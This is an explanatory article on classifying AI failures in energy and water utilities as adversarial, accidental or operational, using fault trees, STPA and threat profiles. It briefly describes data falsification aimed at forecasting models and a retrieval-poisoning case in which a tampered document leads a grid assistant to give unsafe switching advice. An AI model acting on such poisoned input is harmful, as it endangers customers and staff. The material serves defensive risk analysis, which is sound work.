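# Scenario-based threat analysis for AI systems in energy and utilities: classifying failures from evidence

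## AI in energy and water utilities and the parts of a risk scenario

Electricity, gas and water utilities use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, spot faulty equipment, decide which assets to repair first and help operators read alarms. A scenario-based threat analysis describes what could start a failure in one of these systems, how often that is likely to happen, and what harm would follow for customers, staff or equipment. Risk analysts were already applying this method to nuclear reactors in the 1970s.

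An AI failure is an output or action of an AI system, or the absence of one, that departs from what the utility's service requires, whatever the cause. For example, a maintenance model fails if it orders a needless shutdown or if it gives no warning about a cracked turbine blade.

### Where AI sits in a utility's control systems

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and sensors that monitor and run physical equipment such as substations, turbines and pumps. An error in OT can open a breaker or add too much of a treatment chemical to a water supply, whereas an error in an office system may produce a wrong invoice.

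Much of the current vocabulary for AI in this setting comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies, including the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The agencies sort AI uses by the Purdue model, a long-standing scheme that arranges industrial equipment in levels, from the sensor on the pipe up to the head office.

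| Purdue level | What sits there | An AI use at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators (the parts that move a valve or switch) | Sensor readings supply the data that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | A lightweight model inside the controller detects anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the SCADA system, which gathers readings and sends commands | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
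| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, the databases that store readings over time | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary company IT | Language models and agents speed up office and engineering workflows |

Analysts can learn a good deal about how a system's failures spread by looking at its level. A misclassification inside a level 1 controller can change the process within moments, while a wrong answer on the business network usually has to pass through a person or a data link before it affects a pump.

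### Advice and action

Energy and water utilities use three kinds of AI. Predictive models learn patterns from past data and estimate a quantity or a category. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's electric load, describes two typical models in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts how much charge the state's grid batteries hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large customers who can change their consumption. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and the main forecast averages the results of seven kinds of model.

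Language-model assistants compose answers to questions asked in ordinary words. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, has opened one for testing that lets control-room staff ask plain-English questions about alarms and get a structured summary back (EPRI, 2026). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows a similar tool from a US national laboratory running on a model kept on the premises. CISA and its partners place language models mainly on the business networks and predictive models on levels 0 to 3, so these alarm assistants are starting to appear at lower levels than the guidance describes. Their failures can also be hard to study afterwards, because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's answers, and an investigator who repeats the operator's question may not get the bad answer again.

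Agents are programs that process data, make decisions and start actions by themselves. Many have a language model at the core, though some combine other techniques.

Whether a system advises or acts does not depend on the kind of model it contains. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), reports that the California grid operator is piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports. People still make the decisions. The study also describes wildfire detection near power lines, where a predictive model with no conversational ability can trigger the system to cut power to a line when it flags a high fire risk.

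Entergy Louisiana has moved partly in that direction. Its system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing, then reroutes power or sends out crews. Stewart and colleagues repeat the reported figures of 536 outages prevented and more than 48,000 outage minutes avoided. Such figures depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the system, which is hard to check. The same study found that the industry is still cautious about letting AI optimise the grid with full autonomy.

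When AI advises, a risk scenario includes a person who can refuse the advice, and the analyst has to ask how often that person would. Panellists quoted in T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* want staff to understand why a system flagged a defect before dispatching a crew. CISA and its partners warn that when AI acts, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They advise utilities to limit active control without a human in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

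### How far utilities had gone by 2026

In April 2026, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed one executive at each of 60 investor-owned electric utilities in the United States. All 60 utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, meaning predictive and optimisation models. The share was 68% for generative AI (which includes language models), 42% for "physical AI" (such as robots and autonomous drones) and 38% for agents.

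Those percentages combine pilots with working deployments and cover whole companies, so a utility with an agent sorting invoices counts towards the 38% just as one with an agent near a substation does. Deloitte's more informative breakdown by task found that 35% to 52% of respondents had deployed AI in infrastructure maintenance, depending on the use, and 32% to 37% in planning and design. Asset inspection, early fault detection and outage management were furthest along.

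Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) covers industrial operations specifically. In its survey, 17% of utilities reported mature deployment at scale, 45% reported broad deployment across several sites, 23% reported early deployment in some areas, and 15% were still exploring or piloting. Cisco sells equipment for such projects, so its figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with Deloitte's description of predictive AI as a tool in routine use.

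Language models arrived later. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024), an October workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). In August 2025, ERCOT still listed language models only among potential uses. The alarm assistants of 2026 therefore have short operating records.

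There is much less evidence on water. Crichton and colleagues found no current or near-term AI use in the IT or OT of water utilities in the sources they searched, and the federal documents among those sources were dated and short on detail. The finding may reflect the limits of the documents more than actual AI use at water utilities. Either way, the electricity percentages can't be assumed to apply to water.

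Utilities have also adopted AI faster than they have improved their record-keeping. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York's audit of utility AI cited risk in a "growing dependency". A utility without records of what its AI system read and did will often be unable to say why the system failed.

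### Three questions about risk

What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made these three questions the definition of a risk analysis. A full answer is a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and a measure of its damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

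For an AI system, a scenario is a described chain from an initiating cause through an AI failure to a loss of service, safety or equipment. The December 2025 guidance contains a fictional case that serves well as an example. A company wants a model that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. One scenario would run like this: a vibration sensor on the generator drifts and reads too low, the model gives no warning, a bearing fails, and the generator stops on a cold evening when the utility has nothing to replace it. (The risk that CISA and its partners name in their example is premature replacement of equipment. A missed failure looks like the more serious of the two.)

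Kaplan and Garrick describe risk as "probability and consequence". They want to keep both numbers, and they reject ranking scenarios by the product of p and x. Suppose that one failure has a yearly probability of 0.1 and causes customers a total of 100 hours of lost supply, while another has a probability of 0.0001 and causes 100,000 hours. Both products equal 10, but a utility can tolerate the first failure for years, while the second might leave a city without power.

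They do this by sorting the scenarios from least to most damaging and adding up the probabilities from the bottom of the list. Take three scenarios, and assume that at most one of them happens in a year:

| Customer-hours lost | Probability in a year | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Plotting the last column against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. A manager can read from it how likely a loss of any given size is, which an average would not show.

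Each line of the list stands for a category of similar events, and the categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same event twice. For an AI system, a sensor that drifts and an intruder who falsifies the sensor's readings can lead to the same missed warning and the same broken bearing, but they need separate lines because they happen at different rates and different measures prevent them.

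Kaplan and Garrick concede that a list of scenarios is always incomplete, an objection critics had raised against a well-known study of reactor safety, but they reply that the list for every alternative course of action is incomplete too. A utility that switches off its forecasting model and goes back to manual methods can still have unforeseen failures. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy is to add a category called "other" and give it its own probability. There is always some evidence about this category, because any failure that had already happened would be on the list. That evidence carries some weight for a pump design with forty years of service, but very little for an alarm assistant that went into testing this spring.

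Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as 4 wrong recommendations out of 2,000. A probability expresses a state of knowledge, so an analyst can assign one to an event that has never occurred. Utilities will need both, because they have many counts of forecasting errors but hardly any of attacks on AI.

### Causes, and why they are not culprits

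One of the three kinds of cause is adversarial, meaning that someone deliberately produced or exploited the failure. With the same generator, an intruder could lower the stored vibration readings so that the model receives data typical of a healthy machine. CISA and its partners list manipulation of an AI system's data among the risks.

An accidental cause is an unintended defect or event in the model, data, software or equipment, like the drifting sensor. Bad input is also a common problem outside AI. When ERCOT investigated odd prices in its electricity market, it traced most of them to erroneous data going into the program that decides which power plants run. Some of these problems could stay undetected for more than six months.

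A failure has an operational cause when it comes from how people configured, used, maintained or supervised the system, without intent to harm. For example, the generator model might raise so many false alarms that the staff get tired of them and increase the alert threshold. They then get no alert about a bearing that is failing, even though the sensor and the model both work as designed.

Some cases fall near the borders between these categories and need their own rules. A past failure is labelled "undetermined" when investigators cannot tell from the evidence which of the possible causes produced it. Scenarios about the future don't need this label, because the analyst who writes one stipulates the cause.

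Finding the cause of a failure matters because the repair depends on it. In the earlier example of a sensor that reads too low, a utility that blames the model may retrain it on recent data, including the faulty readings, and so teach it that a failing bearing looks normal. A utility that suspects an attack may disconnect the network, change every password and restore the servers from backup, which is expensive and leaves the faulty sensor in place. Conversely, if an intruder is altering the readings after they leave a sound sensor, replacing the sensor won't fix the problem.

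CISA and its partners recommend that staff learn to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses. In this case, a technician could hold a portable vibration meter against the bearing housing. A high reading would show that the recorded values are wrong. To narrow down the cause, the technician could then compare the signal at the sensor with the value in the historian. If both are low, the sensor is probably at fault. If only the stored value is low, something changed it on the way, possibly a wrong scaling factor in the software or a deliberate alteration.

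Cause classification means deciding among those possibilities by assigning the failure to an adversarial, accidental or operational cause, or leaving the cause undetermined. Attribution means identifying the person, group or state responsible for a deliberate act. Classification draws on readings, logs, settings and signs of intent, while attribution needs evidence that links the act to particular people. A utility can establish that someone falsified its data, block the route they used and restore the true readings without learning who did it. If a sensor failed because it was worn out, news that a hostile group has been probing water companies does not make the failure sabotage, although it may be a reason to investigate further.

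Such an analysis covers failures of AI systems in service. Crichton and colleagues distinguish these from the malicious use of AI against infrastructure, for instance to map a utility's network or find new ways into it. An attacker's own AI matters to the analysis only if it makes attacks easier, and so raises the frequency the analyst should expect, or if it alters the traces investigators would use to identify an actor. An attack on a substation that has no AI in it is a problem for ordinary security planning, even if the attacker uses AI.

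## Building scenarios from a loss of service back to its causes

The analyst names an outcome that the utility wants to prevent, then works back through everything that could cause it, intentional or not. This reduces the bias that comes from starting with causes, when analysts tend to list the ones already on people's minds. For control systems, those are mostly attacks. The Atlantic Council's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Prioritization* (2023) describes four general types of cyber scenario in operational technology (OT), and the two that people discuss most both involve an intruder. Those two are not necessarily the ones that operators experience most.

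A fictional distribution utility delivers electricity over local lines to 300,000 customers. It uses a model that forecasts demand at each substation and recommends switching actions. On a hot afternoon, a crew needs to work at substation A, and the model recommends moving 8,000 of A's customers to substation B, which already serves 12,000. The model forecasts that the load on B's transformer will peak at 48 megawatts (MW) that evening. The transformer can carry 55 MW, so the operator accepts. The load instead reaches 61 MW, a protective relay set to act at 60 MW disconnects the transformer, and all 20,000 customers lose supply for three hours.

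### Fault trees and attack trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divide it into four steps. The analyst writes the loss at the top of a page and, below it, the events that could cause it, joined by AND if all of them are necessary or OR if any one is enough. The analyst then breaks down each event in the same way until only basic events remain, such as a meter that stops sending data. The last step is to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the loss.

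For the fictional utility, the top event T is the loss of supply to the 20,000 customers:

T = R AND A AND N

R = R₁ OR R₂ OR R₃

R is a recommendation that will overload B's transformer, A is the operator's acceptance of it, and N means that nobody notices the rising load in time to act. The recommendation can be bad because someone falsified the load readings (R₁), because a fault corrupted them (R₂) or because staff chose an unsuitable setting (R₃). The minimal cut sets are {R₁, A, N}, {R₂, A, N} and {R₃, A, N}. Since A and N appear in every set, reliably preventing either one would prevent the outage, whatever caused the bad recommendation.

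Analysts can multiply the chances of causes joined by AND only if the causes are independent. If R, A and N each had a chance of one in ten and were independent, the chance of all three together would be one in a thousand. But suppose the operator's screen shows the same load readings that go into the model. If those readings are too low, the operator has no reason to refuse and nobody sees the load rise. A and N then follow from R, and the chance of the outage is closer to one in ten. Engineers call this a common cause failure.

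Even in a careful design, safeguards can depend on shared data. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system that helps operators while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel by forecasting how the gas will spread if there is a leak. A separate emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, closes the valves if the gas reaches a flammable concentration, so an error in the AI model can't disable it. However, the AI system and the shutdown use the same hydrogen sensors. A fault that affected enough of those sensors could defeat both, and would be a single-member cut set on a fault tree.

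An event tree runs in the other direction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it in its glossary as a map of the outcomes that could follow a single initiating event.

Working forward from the accepted recommendation, the analyst asks whether staff notice the load rising, whether the relay works, and how soon crews can restore supply from other substations. These questions reveal a worse outcome than the three-hour outage, which happens only if the relay works. If the relay fails, the transformer may burn out, and the outage could last days.

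An attack tree has the same shape as a fault tree, but the event at the top is an attacker's goal. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, popularised the method in 1999. To lower the stored readings for substation B, an intruder would need access to the utility's network AND knowledge of which readings feed the forecast. The analyst can write the cost or skill required beside each step and look for the route that needs the least money or skill. An attack tree gives far more detail about R₁ than a fault tree usually does, but it cannot represent R₂ or R₃, because nobody is pursuing a goal in either.

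### Unsafe control actions

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, covers these accidents as well as those caused by broken parts. It treats safety as a problem of control. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out the method's four steps, which an analyst could apply to the fictional utility as follows.

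The first step is to define the losses and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. Here the loss is an interruption of supply, and the hazard is a transformer loaded above its limit.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure. The operator sends commands to the switches, and meters send load readings to the operator's screen and to the model, which advises the operator. A diagram drawn before the model was introduced would omit this advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) discusses GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to suggest actions in a transmission control room. Before GridOptions, operators had full control over both proposing actions and carrying them out.

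In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to move 8,000 customers from A to B, these might be:

- The operator doesn't give the command, and substation A overloads.
- The operator gives it although B can't carry the extra load.
- The operator gives it too late, or in the wrong order, for example by disconnecting the customers from A before connecting them to B.
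- The operator leaves the transfer in place too long, so that a switching action that was safe at three in the afternoon overloads B at seven.

Analysts can easily miss the last of these if their fault tree begins with a bad recommendation, because the recommendation may have been right when the operator accepted it.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) states that a full description of an unsafe control action should include the controller, the action, the type (how the action is unsafe), the context and the hazard. For this outage, the description would be: "The operator (controller) gives (type) a command to transfer customers to B (action) when B's evening load will exceed 60 MW (context), which overloads the transformer (hazard)."

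The fourth step is to explain why a competent operator would do that. In STPA, every controller, human or machine, has a process model, its picture of what it controls. This operator believes that B's load will peak at 48 MW. The analyst then traces that belief back to false readings, missing readings or a setting that hid the forecast's uncertainty.

*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, and adds a step in which the analyst turns the findings into safety requirements. It also describes STPA as a worst-case method. The analyst asks whether there is any context in which a command would be dangerous, and can answer yes without knowing how often that context arises.

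The work also grows quickly. With six commands, four ways for each to be unsafe and ten yes-or-no conditions in the context, there are 6 × 4 × 2¹⁰ = 24,576 combinations. No team will examine them all, so analysts use judgement to decide which conditions matter, and they may discard a real scenario by mistake.

### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering to protect infrastructure against sabotage by highly skilled attackers. It has four phases. First, the utility's leaders choose the few events that would stop the company from doing its basic job. Second, engineers map the equipment, software, suppliers and staff on which those events depend. Third, the team plays the attacker and works out how to cause each event. Fourth, engineers change the system so that the attack fails or does little damage, even if the attacker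 is already inside the network.

A three-hour outage for about 7% of customers would probably not make the first list, whereas the destruction of several large transformers would. The last phase is still useful at a smaller scale. The fictional utility could install a device at substation B that takes its own current measurements and disconnects only the 8,000 transferred customers when the transformer nears its limit, so the other 12,000 keep their supply. The device would work equally well if the cause were a broken meter, a scenario that a team thinking only about saboteurs might leave out.

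### Templates from the electricity sector

Utilities can start from an existing catalogue of failure scenarios. The National Electric Sector Cybersecurity Organization Resource (NESCOR), a programme led by EPRI, published several versions of it between 2013 and 2015. Each entry briefly describes how something goes wrong with smart meters, distribution equipment or another part of the grid, then lists the vulnerabilities involved, the impact on power delivery and possible remedies. The US Department of Energy published a companion report on how utilities can use these scenarios when setting security requirements, choosing controls and assessing later changes.

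NESCOR counts human error and natural disasters as failures, as well as attacks. One of its general entries covers malicious and non-malicious insiders together, which makes sense for choosing controls because limits on access hinder both. But the combined entry breaks Kaplan and Garrick's rule that categories must not overlap in cause and rate, so a utility has to split it before estimating how often either kind of event happens. The catalogue also predates the current use of AI in control rooms, so an analyst has to add the model, its data and its advice to the older scenarios.

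In July 2026 the US Department of Energy published its *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide* for energy companies. A threat profile is a collection of the scenarios that most concern an organisation. The department recommends starting with potential impacts, which matches the approach of working back from a loss, and it leaves estimates of likelihood to later risk analysis. Its template has nine data elements:

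1. Title and description
2. Targeted organisational function and related assets
3. Potential impacts
4. Resilience and cybersecurity priorities
5. Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the actions an attacker may take
6. Vulnerabilities
7. Key controls
8. Potential actors
9. Potential motives

If the fictional utility tries to enter a scenario in which a communications fault freezes the load readings, it can fill in the title, function, impacts, priorities and controls. The vulnerabilities field is hard to fill in, because the guide defines vulnerabilities as weaknesses that a threat could exploit. The fields for tactics, actors and motives have to stay empty. A team is likely to conclude that the frozen readings don't belong in the form, or to invent an attacker to fill the gaps.

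The guide's first example shows the difficulty. A maintenance contractor at a fictional utility plugs in a storage device without knowing that it carries ransomware, software that locks up computers until the victim pays. Calling the cause adversarial is reasonable because someone created the ransomware, but the example lists the contractor's mistake under tactics, the field for attackers' actions, and lists only financial crime gangs as potential actors.

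The guide mentions accidents only in its definition of "insiders", which includes people who misuse their access accidentally. The motives it suggests for insiders, such as revenge and financial gain, all imply deliberate misuse. That focus is reasonable in a guide to cybersecurity threats, and the department says that users may leave out elements they don't need, but it becomes a problem when a utility uses the same form for every AI failure. A simple fix is to replace the last two fields with "initiating cause" and "records the scenario should leave", and to keep actors and motives as optional details for adversarial scenarios.

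### Three branches to the same outage

With that change, the fictional utility can write three scenarios that all end with the same 20,000 customers losing supply for the same three hours.

| Branch | How the operator comes to accept a bad recommendation | Records it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | An intruder uses a supplier's stolen password to lower the stored load readings for substation B. The model forecasts 48 MW from the false data. | Remote logins at odd times or from unfamiliar addresses; edits in the historian's audit log; stored readings that differ from those in the meter's own memory |
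| Accidental | A communications fault cuts off B's meters. The software fills the gap with the last valid reading, from a cool morning, and the model forecasts 48 MW. | Communications alarms; a long run of identical readings; data-quality flags; higher readings in the meter's own memory |
| Operational | The readings are right. The model gives a central forecast of 48 MW and a cautious upper estimate of 62 MW. A supervisor had earlier told the software to use only the central figure, because the upper one was blocking too much maintenance. | The change request and the approval; old and new settings; the full forecast with its upper estimate; operators' past acceptances and refusals |

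Some records are relevant to every branch: the forecast on the operator's screen, the time of acceptance, the switching log and the relay's measurement of the current when it disconnected the transformer. The relay's record is particularly useful because it doesn't pass through the historian.

In both the adversarial and the accidental branch, the stored readings differ from the meter's, so that difference alone doesn't show intent, as with the generator's vibration readings. The audit log could separate the two branches if the utility had switched it on before the outage and no intruder had erased it. In the operational branch, if the software saves only the central forecast, the upper estimate of 62 MW is lost and the outage looks like an ordinary forecasting error.

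The most practical result of the exercise is that a table like this one shows staff which records to keep. A utility needs those records to reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, which the expert said most utilities could not do.

A different kind of AI system would need different rows. *SoK* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that helps grid operators by searching engineering manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. To investigate this, a utility would need copies of the documents the assistant retrieved, with their versions and origins. The same bad advice could come from an outdated manual that nobody had removed, so the utility would also need those copies to investigate the accidental and operational branches.

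Each row shows only that a cause can lead to the outage, so the three branches aren't necessarily equally likely. Analysts need the utility's own records to estimate how often readings freeze, supervisors change settings or intruders get in.

### What the methods have found in AI systems

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a single deployment, an AI agent that writes code inside a generic AI company. They built the case from public documents, so their findings concern what companies have disclosed rather than how any one company works.

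The three methods revealed different problems. STPA highlighted delays, since a correct intervention is useless if the monitoring that triggers it is too slow. The second method, which checks a plan for missing responsibilities, revealed that someone was named to authorize expanding the agent's deployment but no one to authorize reducing it. The third, which studies how everyday work varies, showed how safeguards could weaken gradually without any single failure. The fictional utility could check its own procedures for the second gap. It may well have specified who can extend the forecasting model to another substation but not who can suspend it during a heatwave.

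Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use fault trees because they thought trees would miss hazards that arise from interactions. They also gave no probabilities, since they had no accepted way to break a loss of control into steps and no past catastrophes to count.

Other researchers have tried to keep probabilities in the analysis. Probabilistic risk assessment assigns a probability to each step in fault and event trees. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), it was first used on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and it relies on analysts being able to specify in advance how a system can fail. The paper calls this a poor fit for language models in open-ended settings, partly because their failures can hide the errors in their output. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a modified version that produces structured estimates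 under uncertainty. It lists AI's adaptability to new contexts and its inscrutability among the main difficulties.

These objections apply more to some utility AI systems than to others. A load forecast is a number, and an analyst can list most of the ways it can be wrong: too high, too low, late or missing. An alarm assistant can write almost anything, including a fluent summary that omits a critical alarm. A fault tree is therefore a reasonable tool for the forecasting model but a much weaker one for the assistant.

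### How much the choice of method and team matters

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to compare fault trees, STPA and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst asks how each component could fail. Three groups of seven applied the methods to the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, and wrote down the safety requirements it found.

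| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all reported requirements | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Average share of all types of requirement | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees and yielded nearly twice as many requirements. The three shares in the first row add up to exactly 1. The sum would be greater than 1 if two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total, so either the lists had nothing in common or the total includes duplicates. The row therefore compares the lengths of the lists, and it can't show what all three methods missed.

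The second row is more informative for a utility. On average, STPA covered 70% of the types of requirement that the three methods found, and the other two methods supplied the remaining 30%. A team that uses only STPA, the best-performing method, can still expect to miss whole kinds of problem. The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, working for two hours at a time, so the differences might be smaller or larger among professionals.

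Results can vary with the analyst as well as the method. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which let others check an analyst's judgements but don't remove the need for judgement.

Older industries have tested this by giving several teams the same problem. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) summarises the ASSURANCE project, in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams studied dependent failures in the same water-supply system at the Grohnde nuclear plant in Germany.

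A utility can copy this design cheaply by asking two teams to list scenarios for the same AI system without consulting each other. It can then use the overlap between the lists to estimate roughly how many scenarios both teams missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. If one team finds 30 scenarios, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the teams have found 36 different scenarios, so about four are probably still missing.

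The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. Real teams share training and habits, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If both teams had used a form with fields for an attacker and a motive, neither would have listed the frozen meter readings, and no one could have told from the calculation that they were missing.

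## Rules for assigning a cause from evidence

An analyst who writes a scenario chooses its cause, but after a real outage a utility has to infer the cause from the surviving records. Two people who read the same records should reach the same conclusion. Government departments and researchers have published several schemes for classifying AI failures, but none fully separates adversarial, accidental and operational causes.

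### What the existing schemes sort

In 2024 the US Department of Energy divided the risks of AI in energy infrastructure into four categories: unintentional failures, attacks against AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. That year the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used three categories for all critical infrastructure: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and deficiencies in an AI system's "planning, structure, implementation, or execution" that lead to malfunctions or other unintended consequences (as quoted by ClearanceJobs).

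According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Security Snippets*, the Department of Energy gives supply-chain compromise its own category, while DHS counts supply-chain weaknesses as design and implementation failures, along with inconsistent maintenance and over-reliance on AI. But "supply chain" only describes how a problem arrived. The problem could be a faulty model from a careless supplier or malicious code that a criminal hid in a sound one.

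The US standards institute's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) covers only attacks, so it has no category for other failures, such as a meter that stopped sending data. It arranges attacks by machine-learning method, by the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This helps an investigator who already suspects an attack to list what the attacker would have needed.

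*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), compiled at MIT, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks partly by intent. It classifies a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even without malice. Suppose the supervisor who hid the upper estimate knew a transformer would occasionally overload and accepted this to get more maintenance done. The outage would be intentional in the MIT scheme, but its cause would still be operational because the supervisor didn't mean to harm anyone.

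About 30% of the risks in the repository had no clear intent. After a program applied the same scheme to real incidents, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 560 as unintentional, 416 as intentional and only 12 (about 1%) as "other". News reports may describe intent more clearly than lists of abstract risks do, or the program may have labelled some incidents intentional or unintentional when they should have been "other".

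The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, also hosts the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme, which handles uncertainty more directly. According to the database's *GMF* page, annotators mark a technical cause as "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the failure and "potential" if it probably did. They also attach the passage that supports each label and can record their reasons. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) reports an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident for the first 41 incidents, with just over half of all labels marked only "potential".

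GMF annotators use the labels others gave to similar incidents as a guide. If those earlier labels were guesses, the guesses can spread through the database and look like a pattern. A utility should avoid copying this weakness.

Applied to the three branches of the substation outage, the schemes give these results:

| Scheme | Intruder lowers the stored readings | Communications fault freezes them | Supervisor hides the upper estimate |
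|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Attack against AI | Unintentional failure | Unintentional failure |
| DHS | Attack on an AI system | Design or implementation failure | Design or implementation failure |
| NIST | An attack, then sorted by stage, goal and knowledge | No category | No category |
| MIT | Intentional | Unintentional | Depends on what the supervisor expected |
| GMF | A technical cause, such as unsafe access | A technical cause, such as missing data | Possibly none, since the software worked as designed |

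Both departments put the frozen readings and the supervisor's setting in the same category, although fixing the readings requires repairing a data link and fixing the setting problem requires changing who can approve settings.

*SoK*, a 2026 review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, makes a broader criticism of taxonomies organised by attack type. In its example, a grid assistant retrieves a document that an attacker has altered. Such a taxonomy would split this one event into prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads), data poisoning, supply-chain compromise, model misuse and operator deception. These labels don't explain how one altered document became a problem for the whole grid. CSIRO's researchers prefer to track mechanisms, such as how the problem entered, how it spread and why operators lost control.

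They are right about the splitting, which would also distort a utility's statistics because one outage could appear five times in a count of attacks. But the cause can't be determined from their mechanisms, since bad advice from an outdated manual could spread through the same connected tools without an attacker. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a database can use several taxonomies at once because they are used to answer different questions. A utility can record the mechanism in one field and the cause in another.

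### From records to a label

Staff should begin the investigation by saving copies of the model version and its settings, the inputs it received, its complete outputs, the operator's actions and the access logs, before anyone restarts, retrains or restores the system. Restoring a server from backup may get a forecasting system working again but erase the only trace of an intruder.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving the organisational context as well, including design changes made after deployment, documented safeguards and the route for approving or escalating decisions. In the operational branch of the outage, the change request links the missing upper estimate to the supervisor's decision. Sidhu and colleagues also discuss marking each date as known, estimated or unknown. This matters for times too, because if the meter's clock runs four minutes ahead of the historian's, an edit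 can seem to come before the reading it altered.

Next, the investigator writes observations and inferences in separate columns. For example, "The historian holds 61 identical readings for substation B between 09:10 and 14:10" is an observation, and "The communications link failed" is an inference from it. If someone later discovers that an intruder had been feeding an old value into the database, the investigator needs to revise only the inference.

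In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 public incidents and assumed the worst case whenever a report didn't establish that harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the researchers coded the case as if the decision had been wrong. This method is defensible for ranking possible harms, but a utility that used it to assign causes would record suspicions as facts.

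The investigator then lists the rival causes and the evidence each should leave, preferably before opening the logs. If B's stored readings are too low, the cause could be an intruder, a failed link or a wrong scaling factor. The earlier table of three branches lists the traces the first two should leave, and an intruder's false values may also follow a believable daily curve. With a wrong scaling factor, the stored values should be the same fraction of the meter's values at every hour, starting on the day of a software change.

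The list should go beyond "the operator accepted bad advice". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points to a scheme from aviation that classifies causes at four levels, including unsafe supervision and organisational influence. For the substation, that means asking who approved the forecast settings and why maintenance crews were under pressure.

The investigator records one or more causes and a confidence grade. Words such as "probably" mean different things to different people, so the utility should define each grade as a probability range. It might use "known" for a probability above 95%, "probable" for 70% to 95%, and "undetermined" for anything lower. An undetermined entry should also name the causes that are still possible, as in "Undetermined: adversarial or accidental", so that the next investigator has something to test.

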